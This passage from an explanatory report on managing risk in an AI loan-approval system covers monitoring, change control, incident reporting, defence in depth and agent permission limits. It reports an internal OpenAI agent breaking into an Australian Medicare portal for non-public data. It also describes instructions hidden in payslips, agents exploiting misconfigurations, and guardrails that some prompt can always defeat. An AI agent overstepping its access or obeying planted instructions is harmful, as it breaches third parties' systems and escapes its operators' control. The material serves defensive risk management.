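| 400 | 15 errors | 1.6% of weeks | 64% | 1.6 weeks | 67 hours |
| 800 (every draft) | 25 errors | 2.1% of weeks | 92% | 1.1 weeks | 133 hours |

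Raising the sample from 200 to 400 requires nearly one more full-time officer and saves most of a week. Raising it again to 800 requires about two more officers and saves only half a week, which is probably not worthwhile. The bank could instead keep the sample at 200 and lower the alarm threshold to seven errors. It would then catch a doubling in 69% of weeks, but it would also get a false alarm about every nine weeks, and people who get that many may stop investigating them properly.

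The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing has changed. If the error rate rose from 2% to 2.5%, there would be 200 more wrong drafts a year, and the weekly rule would take about 15 weeks on average to trigger an alarm. Problems confined to a small group are also hard to detect. Recent immigrants supply about ten of the 200 drafts checked each week. If their error rate rose from 2% to 20%, the expected weekly total would rise only from four errors to about six, and the alarm would sound in about one week in eight. The bank should total this group's errors separately over several months, or oversample the group.

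Random samples are even less useful for catching rare and serious errors. If these occur at the bank's limit of 0.1%, a weekly sample of 200 contains one every five weeks on average. Morrison Foerster report that, under the OCC's framework for examiners, monitoring may cover average performance as well as low-frequency events that could cause material harm. To catch such events, the bank needs an automatic check on every case, such as the program that compares stated income with salary payments. The number of mismatches the program stops is also a useful signal. If it usually stops two a month and suddenly stops 15, the model has probably got worse at reading payslips, even though no wrong payment has gone out.

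Some errors, such as unaffordable loans, take longer to appear than these checks allow for. In the meantime, the bank can monitor the inputs, such as the share of applicants who are students or who send phone photos. A shift in these inputs shows that the test cases no longer resemble the applicants, though it doesn't prove that decisions have got worse. Shelby recommends deciding in advance how much miscalibration counts as a failure, to avoid arguing about the threshold during one.

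Researchers are trying to make monitoring less laborious and more informative. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that combines many machine-made labels with a small set of true ones and limits the rate of false alarms. At the bank, a second model could mark all 800 drafts while officers marked a few. Banerjee and Raju object that such monitors can detect that risk has crossed a threshold without identifying its source. Their own framework estimates how much of the risk comes from the data, hardware and model. Its mathematical guarantees depend on stated assumptions, and the basic version has no component for human oversight, so it could misattribute a decline caused by hurried officers.

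### Which changes need a new test

By the time an alarm sounds, some applicants have already had a wrong answer. Change control can prevent part of that harm, because someone has to decide, before a change reaches applicants, how much of the old evidence still applies. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may reassess a use of AI whenever a material change occurs, and may revisit privacy when the model, provider, data or purpose changes. The bank still has to decide what "material" means for its own system. A short list, agreed in advance, would save time:

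| Change | What the bank does first |
|---|---|
| New wording in the refusal letter | Reruns its fixed set of test cases and reads the letters |
| Score threshold moves from 60 to 58 | Recalculates recent decisions, by group, and asks the credit committee to approve |
| New version of the language model | Reruns the fixed set and the attack tests, then does a shadow run |
| Loans offered to a new group, such as students | Tests fresh cases from that group and updates the impact assessment |
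| Permission to release money | Treats the system as new |

Small changes can add up. If an engineer edits the prompt ten times and each edit seems too minor to test, the tenth prompt may have little in common with the one that passed testing. The bank should compare each new prompt with the last version it fully tested, rather than with the version just before it.

Urgent security fixes need a faster process. If attackers are already using a flaw in the program that reads scanned documents, a four-week shadow run would take too long. The bank could rerun the fixed test set the same day, install the fix, lower the daily limit on automatic approvals and finish the other tests afterwards.

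### Pinning, rolling back and unannounced updates

To control changes, the bank has to pin the model version by naming it in every request (4.2, say), so that the provider's service doesn't substitute the newest one. Changing the prompt, the threshold or the rule for choosing documents can alter decisions just as much as changing the model, so the bank should store all of these with the model version as one numbered release. If something goes wrong, it can then restore the whole release. Restoring only the old model would pair it with the new prompt, a combination nobody had tested.

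Rolling back a faulty release stops new errors but leaves the decisions it already made in place. If the release ran for ten working days, it handled about 1,600 applications, and the bank has to rerun them on the earlier release to find the people it should contact. Sometimes the bank can't roll back, because the provider has retired the old version or because that version has the security flaw the update fixed.

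A supplier may also change a model without changing its name. Shelby acknowledges that firms can hardly monitor degradation in a service whose internals they cannot see and whose version may change without notice. A partial remedy is for the bank to regularly run a group of cases with known answers, which Shelby calls a canary set. If the bank runs the same 50 old applications every morning, and 1% of decisions normally change between identical runs, it should expect about one changed decision every two days. Five changes in one morning would happen by chance less than once in 5,000 runs.

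The bank would then switch to its previous release, or send every application to officers, and ask the provider what had changed. Because the set runs daily, the bank would need to recheck only the decisions made since the previous morning. It would test the altered model as a new version before using it again. A canary set misses any change that doesn't affect its 50 cases, which is a reason to include some difficult ones, such as blurred photographs and applicants with two payslips.

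### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

The bank still has to make loan decisions when it has no earlier version to return to or the provider's service fails altogether. Shelby sorts dependence on AI into three classes. A system is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort, degradable if staff or fixed rules could keep the service running in a reduced form, and irreducible if no workable alternative exists. Shelby also considers how critical the service is, and would bring the most dangerous combination, an irreducible system in a critical service, to the board.

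According to Shelby, a fallback "documented but not resourced is not a control", though many firms would describe their systems as degradable because people could take over. Staff have to be available, still know how to do the work without the AI, and practise it often enough. If a firm has closed the manual process or let it decay, it has no working fallback and the system is irreducible, regardless of what the firm's register lists.

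The loan bank fails the first condition because it has two officers and would need 11 to decide each day's applications by hand. It could train nine people from its branches and have them decide real applications by hand one day a quarter. It could also keep a simple rule that approves only the clearest cases and leaves the rest to the officers. Both options cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so it is tempting to cut them. Shelby similarly warns that the contact centre behind a customer-service assistant stops being a real fallback once its staff is reduced.

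Shelby's framework is a proposal with invented examples, and the paper includes no count of firms with fictional fallbacks. The argument is still persuasive, because a firm that buys AI to save labour has an obvious reason to stop paying for that labour.

Switching suppliers may not help if both products run on the same underlying model. Shelby also notes that a single model provider may support a customer assistant, document analysis and several office tools, none of them critical alone, so a bank that assesses each use separately will underestimate the damage from losing that provider. Shelby recommends connecting to models through software that lets the firm replace one with another. This makes the technical switch quick, but the replacement also has to pass the bank's tests. Unless the bank has tested it in advance, running the 3,000 cases needed to show a serious error rate below 0.1%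 would take weeks.

### From an alarm to a report

Suppose that in spring 2028, after the high-risk duties have started, the weekly recheck finds 11 errors in 200 drafts. At the normal rate, that would happen about once in 400 weeks. Seven of the 11 are refusals of applicants with foreign payslips, and the bank installed a new release ten working days ago. The head of consumer lending restores the previous release that morning and tells the provider. Her staff save the faulty release's logs, full outputs and settings before anyone changes them. They then rerun 1,600 applications on both releases, find 48 people whom the earlier release would have approved, and write to them.

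The bank might not have to report this to a regulator. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A wrong refusal usually causes none of these. But if the 48 refusals amount to unlawful discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin, the last category would probably apply.

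The deadlines appear in the European Commission's *Article 73* page:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement (such as the same unlawful practice in at least three member states) | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and the days run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. When awareness begins is open to dispute. The bank saw 11 errors on Monday, but its lawyers might need two weeks to decide whether they amount to discrimination. The article allows an incomplete first report, so there is little excuse for waiting.

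The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers may want to patch the faulty version first, so the provider should keep an untouched copy. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification.

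Under this article, a provider that already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law has to report only breaches of fundamental rights obligations. This could apply to a bank that builds its own loan system, but probably not to a software company that sells one.

If the deployer finds the incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the provider's reporting duties pass to the deployer. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* reports that draft Commission guidance treats 24 hours without an answer as failure to reach the provider. A bank that emails its provider on a Friday evening and gets no reply could therefore have to write the report itself on Saturday, without access to the model.

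Responsibilities are less clear outside the EU's high-risk rules. On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. The bulletin on the resulting report, IR 8621, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. NIST also plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. These plans suggest that a bank shouldn't yet expect NIST to set out who is responsible for what, and should specify this in its contract.

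*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also suit deployers. They include severity scores, drills, and a channel through which outsiders can report problems. The practices cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. If an attacker hides instructions in a payslip and the loan agent obeys, the agent's action counts as instructed, so the bank would treat the case primarily as a cyberattack. The agencies also define near misses. The bank could record these too, such as when an agent tries to open a second customer's file and is denied access, because the next agent may have broader permissions even though nobody was harmed this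 time.

### The Medicare portal breach

An incident in Australia shows how long each step can take. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

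| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date, after a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

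The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email. OpenAI had written to a public tip address that the agency's staff checked once a day, and a weekend fell between their reading the email and starting to validate it. The agency therefore had an inbound reporting channel of the kind that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend, but it was slow. The bank could test its own channel by sending it a false report on a Friday night and timing how long it takes for someone to call the head of consumer lending.

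Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". His government plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies that fail to notify it rapidly of cybersecurity incidents. A government-commissioned review also suggested a criminal offence for companies that develop a harmful model and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

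A strict notification rule would address the 29 days or more between OpenAI's record of the breach and its email. The EU's limit of 15 days is about half that, although an internal research agent would probably not count as a high-risk system under the Act. The 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach are harder to regulate, because a deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident doesn't make the company look for incidents sooner. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the evidence had apparently been in its records for weeks. Requiring companies to monitor agents while they run, or to review their records within a fixed time, would address that delay more directly.

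Services Australia also had no role in developing, deploying or using the agent. It had no contract with OpenAI for this work and no instructions for use, and it learned that the agent existed from the email about the breach. A bank whose loan agent can reach outside websites could put another organisation in the same position, so the bank's incident plan needs a way to find and warn people who have never heard of the system.

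## Defence in depth and where framework requirements fit in it

The bank uses its incident plan only after other safeguards have failed. Security specialists expect some safeguards to fail, so they use several different ones, and harm then requires more than one to fail. This approach is called defence in depth. Some of the steps that an AI risk framework requires add a safeguard, or layer, while others only show whether the existing layers work. Several layers can also fail together.

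### From castle walls to reactors and computers

Castle builders used defence in depth. At Beaumaris in Wales, begun in 1295, an attacker who crossed the moat still had to climb a low outer wall while archers shot at him from a higher inner one. Armies later used open ground in a similar way. In 1917 the German army held its front trenches in France thinly and kept most of its troops further back, so that an attack lost momentum before it met the main force.

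In a typical nuclear power plant, ceramic fuel pellets trap most of the radioactive material, metal tubes enclose the pellets, a steel vessel holds the tubes and a concrete building surrounds the vessel. In 1996 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency described five levels of defence, which run from preventing faults in normal operation to protecting people nearby after a release.

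The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi showed how one cause can defeat several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. An earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the emergency generators started as planned. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site and disabled nearly all of the generators or the electrical equipment that connected them, and three reactors melted down. The plant had many generators, but most were within reach of the same wave.

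Around 2000 the US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted defence in depth for computer networks, and stressed that it needed trained people and sound procedures as well as technology. An office might combine a password, a code sent to the user's phone and offline backups. A thief who steals the password still lacks the phone, and a criminal who encrypts the office's files cannot reach the backups.

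The best-known analogy for defence in depth comes from a 2000 *British Medical Journal* article by the British psychologist James Reason, which compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that open, close and move, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices briefly line up. Some holes come from what Reason called active failures, such as an officer signing a wrong draft. Others come from latent conditions that managers and designers create long before the accident, such as a workload of 182 drafts a day. A latent condition is often worse because it can open holes in several slices. A bank cannot use the analogy to estimate how big the holes are or how often they move together.

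### Preventing, detecting and correcting

Safeguards act at different moments. In the version of the loan system that approves small loans by itself, the €5,000 limit prevents a large wrong payment, the officers' weekly recheck detects a rise in errors, and restoring the previous release and writing to the people affected correct the damage.

Suppose a fault would produce ten bad loans a day, a preventive check stops nine of them, and staff need five days to notice the problem and two more to stop it. The bank makes 10 × 0.1 × 7 = 7 bad loans. Without the check, it would make 70. With the check but no detection, it would make about 220 in a working year. Prevention reduces how many bad loans the bank makes each day, while detection shortens the fault only if someone acts on the alarm.

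A bank that invests only in prevention may not notice when its check stops working, because a broken check gives the same result as a working one with nothing to block. The check should therefore record what it stops. Correction is the easiest part to neglect, because it costs money only after something has gone wrong, and the bank would rather assume that nothing will go wrong.

### The arithmetic of layers

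Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of failures. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. With the 20 misread incomes a year in the earlier example, one bad loan would get through every 50 years.

Now suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's misses come from a shared cause, such as photographs too dark for any of them to read properly. In 2% of cases all three miss together. The other 8% of misses remain independent, so the share that gets through is about

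0.02 + 0.08³ = 0.0205,

or about 2%, twenty times as much as before. The bank would make a bad loan every two and a half years. Each safeguard by itself still misses about 10%, so tests of one safeguard at a time would not reveal the difference.

| Number of safeguards | Gets through if they fail independently | Gets through if a fifth of the misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
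| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% |

A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would add very little, because 2% of failures get past every safeguard that has it. A fourth safeguard without that weakness would cut the share of failures that get through from 2.05% to about 0.6%, even if it missed 30% of failures on its own. The bank should therefore prefer a mediocre safeguard of a different kind to a good one that resembles those it already has.

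Even if different people built the safeguards, the bank cannot assume that they fail independently. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same missile-defence program without working together. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some cases were hard for everyone.

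### Shared causes in AI systems

The most obvious shared cause of failure is using one model both to produce an answer and to check it. If an unusual payslip layout leads the model to read yearly income as monthly, it will often make the same mistake when asked to check the answer. Using a different company's model helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time.

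A bank can also depend on one supplier for several controls. The loan system's provider might supply the monitoring dashboard and store the logs. If a faulty update makes the agent approve too much and stops the dashboard from refreshing, the dashboard will still show the normal figures from before the update. The bank may not notice this dependence when it buys the products, especially if the products have different names.

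Test data can also share faults with training data. If the same old applications appear in both, a system may do well on the test because it has already learned those answers. A less visible fault is treating the bank officers' past decisions as the correct answers. If the officers habitually undervalued income from part-time work, the system learns to do the same, its undervaluation scores as correct on the test, and a validator sees excellent results.

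To find such causes, the bank can list the model, supplier, data, network, account and staff that each safeguard depends on, and look more closely at anything that appears more than once. Staff are easy to leave off the list. An officer who reviews a doubtful approval is not an independent check if her screen shows only the income figure that the agent extracted, because she and the agent then share a source of error. The bank can find further dependencies with a practice shutdown, in which it cuts its connection to one supplier for an hour and sees which safeguards stop working.

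A rule-based program is often the cheapest way to get a safeguard that fails differently from an AI model. For AI tools that defend computer networks, the Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes among its 16 policy options a fallback to fixed rules or manual procedures when the AI fails. It also includes human authorisation for consequential actions the AI initiates. The report presents these as options for policymakers rather than recommendations.

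### Limits on what an agent may do

Permission limits are among the few safeguards that still work after a model has gone wrong. They follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access that its task requires. For the loan agent, the bank might set these limits:

- The agent can open only the application it is deciding, and its access ends when it finishes.
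- It can contact one credit bureau and no other outside service.
- It can request payments of up to €5,000, and only to an account in the applicant's name.
- It cannot change its own instructions or limits.

As with access rights, the bank should enforce the €5,000 limit outside the model. If the payment system rejects any amount above the limit, the model cannot cause a larger payment, whatever it outputs. A limit on each payment is not enough, because a fraudster who wants €50,000 can send ten applications under ten names. The bank also needs to limit the total paid per day and per receiving account, and perhaps per device used to apply.

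The bank can also use one component to read the uploaded payslip and another to request payments. The first component has no other permissions and passes only a few fixed fields to the second, such as a monthly income and a date. An instruction hidden in the payslip, such as "approve this loan", cannot pass through a field that accepts only a number. A false income figure could still get through, so the bank still needs to compare the stated income with salary payments.

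NIST, NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommend further limits for agents. Where possible, an agent should reach the network only through a monitored gateway that allows approved destinations, and should run on single-use infrastructure. At the bank, discarding the infrastructure after each use would prevent instructions hidden in one applicant's file from remaining in the system when the agent opens the next. The agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. A forgotten test account with access to payments is therefore more dangerous than it was with older software, which would not have searched for it.

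Tight limits cause trouble too. If the agent cannot open a spouse's file, it cannot process a joint application, and someone will ask for an exception. After 20 exceptions, the agent may have access to most of the bank's records, although each exception was reasonable. Expiry dates help, because someone then has to justify each exception again to renew it.

Limits also do not stop mistakes that fall within them. An unaffordable €4,000 loan to an honest applicant passes every limit in the list. Limits mainly reduce how much can go wrong before someone notices.

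The leaders and experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission frameworks third in importance among AI security priorities. They ranked a risk management framework for agents only tenth in importance but fourth in cost-effectiveness. This order is plausible because a framework costs little to write and can help many organisations, but an agent with unlimited access to payments remains dangerous whatever framework its owner follows.

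### What security bodies have published

NIST has not yet finalised any of the three documents it is writing to work together: a list of attacks, a selection of controls against them, and a guide to which results matter most.

The list of attacks is furthest along. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy that focuses on attacks on agents. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and it also describes mitigations. Comments close on 18 December. Vassilev's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) remains the latest final edition until NIST finishes the draft.

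The controls will come from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay adapts a selection of them to a particular kind of system. NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. So far it has issued only a concept paper and an outline of the predictive AI overlay, *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026). The outline assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's standard controls for a moderate-impact system. Its candidates for the AI overlay include least privilege, event logging, input checks, output filters and fail-safe procedures. They also include "accountability and traceability", so the security catalogue already covers part of what AI risk frameworks require.

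NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* page lists credit underwriting as an example of predictive AI. The bank's system would also need the volumes on generative AI and agents, because it reads documents with a language model and approves loans by itself. NIST says that organisations can combine overlays, but it planned to release the agent volume last. NIST had intended to publish the first drafts by June 2026, but in October its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page, which carried the project's new name, still listed no full draft. The outline gives 2027 as the date for the finished series, if resources allow.

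The guide to priorities is a profile of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which is voluntary and sorts security work into govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. For the bank, these could mean protecting the loan agent, using AI to find suspicious applications, and preparing for payslips that criminals forge with AI. The profile is a preliminary draft from December 2025 and is not meant to replace existing frameworks. NIST held three working sessions on it in spring 2026 and is still reviewing comments, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page.

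In April 2024 the NSA and agencies from five countries issued shorter, final guidance for organisations that, like the bank, run AI systems built by others. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) lists improving the systems' confidentiality, integrity and availability as one aim. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) notes that the right setup depends on the system's complexity, the organisation's money and expertise, and whether the system runs on the organisation's premises or in the cloud.

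In May 2026 six agencies from the same five countries followed with *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, whose lead publisher is Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC). According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, the guidance calls for a "layered defence" and warns that risks such as excessive privileges and accountability gaps can interact unpredictably. It also says organisations should ideally use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data.

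A bank that followed this last point strictly would not let an agent approve loans, since the agent reads payslips and sends money. But the guidance is voluntary, and the bank could still follow its advice to deploy agents incrementally (ASD's ACSC, 2026). It might begin with loans of up to €500 for existing customers and a limit of ten a day, so it would lose at most €5,000 a day. It could raise the limits after a few months of good results.

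Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only binding text in this group. It requires providers to design high-risk systems with an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. The article also covers resilience to internal errors and deliberate attacks, such as tampering with training data, and lists measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve them.

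Under Article 15, a provider may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. A backup with the same design as the main system may not help much. On the first Ariane 5 flight in 1996, the rocket's main and backup guidance units ran the same software. Both shut down when the same value became too large for the software to handle, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. A loan system with two copies of one language model has the same weakness. The provider could claim redundancy under Article 15, but an inspector would have good reason to ask how the copies differ.

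| Document | What it offers the bank | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft taxonomy | Names for attacks on agents | Public draft, open for comment until 18 December |
| NIST's control overlays | Specific controls for each type of AI | Concept paper and one outline |
| NIST's AI profile of the Cybersecurity Framework | Priorities | Preliminary draft, comments under review |
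| Joint guidance on deployment (2024) | Advice on running bought systems | Published, voluntary |
| Joint guidance on agents (2026) | Advice on permissions and gradual use | Published, voluntary |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Design duties for the provider | Law, applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |

### Where each requirement fits

The requirements from earlier sections do different jobs in the version that approves small loans:

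| Requirement | Job | Use in the self-approving version | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | Prevent | The payment system rejects any loan above €5,000 and any approval after the 80th of the day | Staff keep adding exceptions |
| Automatic income check | Prevent | A program compares income with salary payments before the money goes out | The program reads the wrong account |
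| Human review | Prevent or detect | An officer decides the cases that the check holds back | She sees only the agent's summary |
| Monitoring | Detect | Officers recheck a weekly sample | The errors affect too few people to show up |
| Stopping, rollback and appeal | Correct | The bank restores the last release and contacts borrowers | The provider has retired the old version |
| Impact assessment | Choose the safeguards | Staff list who could be hurt and decide which controls to add | Nobody thinks of the hazard |
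| Testing | Show whether safeguards work | Testers plant income errors and count how many reach payment | The planted errors are too easy |
| Documentation and logs | Show what happened | The log records both income figures for each loan | The log omits a field |
| Audit | Show whether people do what they promised | Auditors check that the daily limit is switched on | The auditors read only the policy |
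| Accountability | Keep the safeguards maintained | The head of consumer lending must explain any safeguard that is off | Nobody asks her |

The first five requirements can prevent a bad loan or reduce the harm from one. The others affect how well those five work. A requirement can belong to either group, depending on how the bank uses it. A test is a preventive safeguard if it blocks a faulty release, but it only provides information if the bank launches regardless of the result. A log becomes part of detection when a program searches it for unusual patterns.

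Testing is not a layer in the arithmetic, but it makes existing layers more dependable by limiting how long a failure lasts. Suppose the income check stops working once every five years without anyone noticing. If staff test it once a year, each breakdown lasts about six months on average, and the check is out of action about 10% of the time. If they test it every month, each breakdown lasts about two weeks on average, and the check is out of action less than 1% of the time.

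Accountability works more slowly. The income check holds back 1,000 sound applications a year, and staff will eventually ask to loosen it. If they raise the permitted mismatch from 10% to 50%, the check will still catch a yearly income that the agent reads as monthly, but will miss an income that the agent overstates by 40%. Someone who answers for the bad loans has a reason to look at what the looser check would miss before agreeing to the change. If nobody looks, the bank may keep the safeguard on its list long after it has stopped being useful.

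### Attackers, honest mistakes and unfair rules

Huang and colleagues separate safety, which concerns unintended failures such as model errors, from security, which concerns deliberate attacks. Multiplying the layers' failure rates to estimate how often all of them will fail works for failures that occur more or less at random, such as errors on dark photographs, but not for attacks, because an attacker can repeat whatever gets through, as in adversarial testing.

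Attackers may also reach the system in different ways. Huang and colleagues consider outsiders who use its normal interface, people who tamper with its suppliers' components, and insiders with access to its data. At the bank, a filter on uploaded documents could stop an applicant's hidden instruction, but not a loan officer who edits records. The payment limit would apply in both cases, which is a good reason to put limits close to the harm they are meant to prevent.

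Attackers have repeatedly bypassed the guardrails that developers place on language models. According to NIST, its scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof extends the reasoning of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a system built on a finite number of rules has limits on what it can prove. It shows that a successful prompt always exists, but not how to find one.

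Vassilev also says that some prompt can potentially defeat "any defensive infrastructure" around an AI system. This seems too broad if it includes simple limits outside the model. He explains that guardrails are difficult because people can express a harmful request in endless ways. But a payment system that compares €50,000 with a limit of €5,000 does not need to interpret language. Someone could still attack the payment system itself, but a clever prompt alone would not get the payment past the limit.

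Vassilev's advice fits defence in depth well. Organisations should keep searching for successful prompts, update the guardrails, and limit the damage when an attack works, until attacks cost more than they bring in. Suppose an attacker spends €30,000 finding a hidden instruction that works. If he gets ten loans of €5,000 before the bank reacts, he gains €20,000. If limits and a quick shutdown hold him to four loans, he loses €10,000. However, if five banks use the same product, he can collect €20,000 from each and make a €70,000 profit. Vassilev notes that attackers often reuse a weakness in this way, so a bank's security depends partly on how quickly the provider warns it about attacks on other customers.

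AI risk frameworks cover problems that have no attacker. A perfectly secure loan system, with valid logins and a complete log, can still refuse recent immigrants too often because their credit histories are short. A firewall also wouldn't stop the bank from using the system for mortgages, which nobody tested it for. NIST plans to start from its taxonomy of attacks when it chooses the controls in its overlays. This is a sensible way to find security controls, but it could easily miss hazards that have no attacker.

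Extra layers can make unfair treatment worse. Suppose three checks each wrongly hold back 5% of sound applications, independently. Together they hold back 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If each check holds back 15% of sound applications from self-employed people, whose income is irregular, about 39% of those applications are held back. Both totals are lower if the checks tend to hold back the same applications. A security team that counts only the bad loans it prevents will not see these delays, and the affected applicants may go to another lender.

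People in each tradition therefore need the other's questions. A security specialist can ask what happens if someone wants the system to fail, while someone who handles complaints can ask whom it hurts when everything works as planned.

### Whether more steps mean more depth

A bank can test whether a framework step is a layer of defence by considering what would change immediately if the step were removed. Without the payment limit, the next faulty approval could cost far more than €5,000. Removing the impact assessment would change nothing that day, but when the bank later started lending to students, nobody would consider what might go wrong. By this test most framework steps are not layers, although removing enough of them would weaken the layers over time.

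People who defend the broader use of the term can point to Reason, whose Swiss cheese model included managers' decisions as well as physical barriers. A risk officer who can refuse a launch, and sometimes does, is a real safeguard because each refusal prevents every error the system would have made. The same is true of an audit that can close a project.

Adding more safeguards also doesn't guarantee that the most dangerous gap closes. In the tests by Huang and colleagues described earlier, stronger controls left the worst remaining attack as feasible as before. Similarly, a bank that adds whichever framework steps are cheapest may still leave its payment account without a limit.

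A more serious objection is that paperwork layers share one cause of failure, the organisation's own incentives. The people who write the impact assessment, choose the test cases and approve the launch all work for the same bank and know the launch date. Suppose three reviews each miss 20% of the launches that the bank should stop. If they fail independently, 0.8% of those launches get through. If half of each review's misses come from pressure to launch, and that pressure makes all three miss the same launches, the figure is 0.1 + 0.1³, or about 10%. A fourth internal review under the same pressure would hardly change it. An outside reviewer who misses 40% but is not under that pressure would cut it to about 4%.

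The Nimrod inquiry describes a case much like this. The manufacturer wrote the aircraft's safety case, a team at the defence ministry managed the work, and another company acted as independent adviser. The adviser supported the sign-off without properly reviewing the reports. A chart of the process would have shown several layers of review, but the general belief that the aircraft was safe had affected all three organisations.

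Redundancy can also make each reviewer less careful. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that people with backup may do less because they expect someone else to catch the problem. If three reviewers who would each miss 10% of problems alone relax until each misses half, 12.5% get past all three, compared with 10% for one careful reviewer. Giving each reviewer a separate question helps, because none of them can then assume that another has done the work. One could check the income figures, another the treatment of small groups and a third the payment limits.

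The objection about incentives applies less to safeguards that operate without anyone's approval, such as a payment limit, which still holds the day before a launch unless someone has raised it. The objection also applies less to people who gain by finding faults. The bank could pay outside testers for each serious flaw they find, and let refused applicants appeal to an ombudsman. The testers would still not be entirely independent, because the bank chooses them and sets their budget, and the executive who approves that budget may be the one whose launch they could stop.

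## Whether organisations comply and whether harm falls

Whether organisations follow the frameworks is a separate question from whether following them reduces harm. A bank can adopt a framework and follow only the convenient parts, or follow every step and still refuse as many good applicants as before. The evidence on compliance is better than the evidence on harm reduction, though it comes mostly from the United States and is often hard to interpret.

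### The federal deadline of 3 April 2026

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices in M-25-21 to their high-impact AI or stop using it. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The article gives no overall tally, but it describes 15 agencies by name. Two of them appear twice in this table:

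| Outcome | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Reported that they had met the requirements | Labor, NASA, Veterans Affairs |
| Still had requirements to meet for a high-impact use | State, Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Moved uses out of the high-impact class | Energy, EPA |
| Used a waiver | Energy |
| Had identified no high-impact uses | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration |
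| Published an inventory without risk levels | General Services Administration |
| Neither replied nor published an updated inventory | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security |

Only three of the 15 reported full compliance, and NASA's inventory partly contradicts its report. The agency told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but the inventory listed the monitoring protocols as unfinished and the independent review as incomplete. Veterans Affairs had 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopy results. It filled in nine compliance fields for these uses, but a completed field is weaker evidence than a test report because it shows only that someone wrote an answer.

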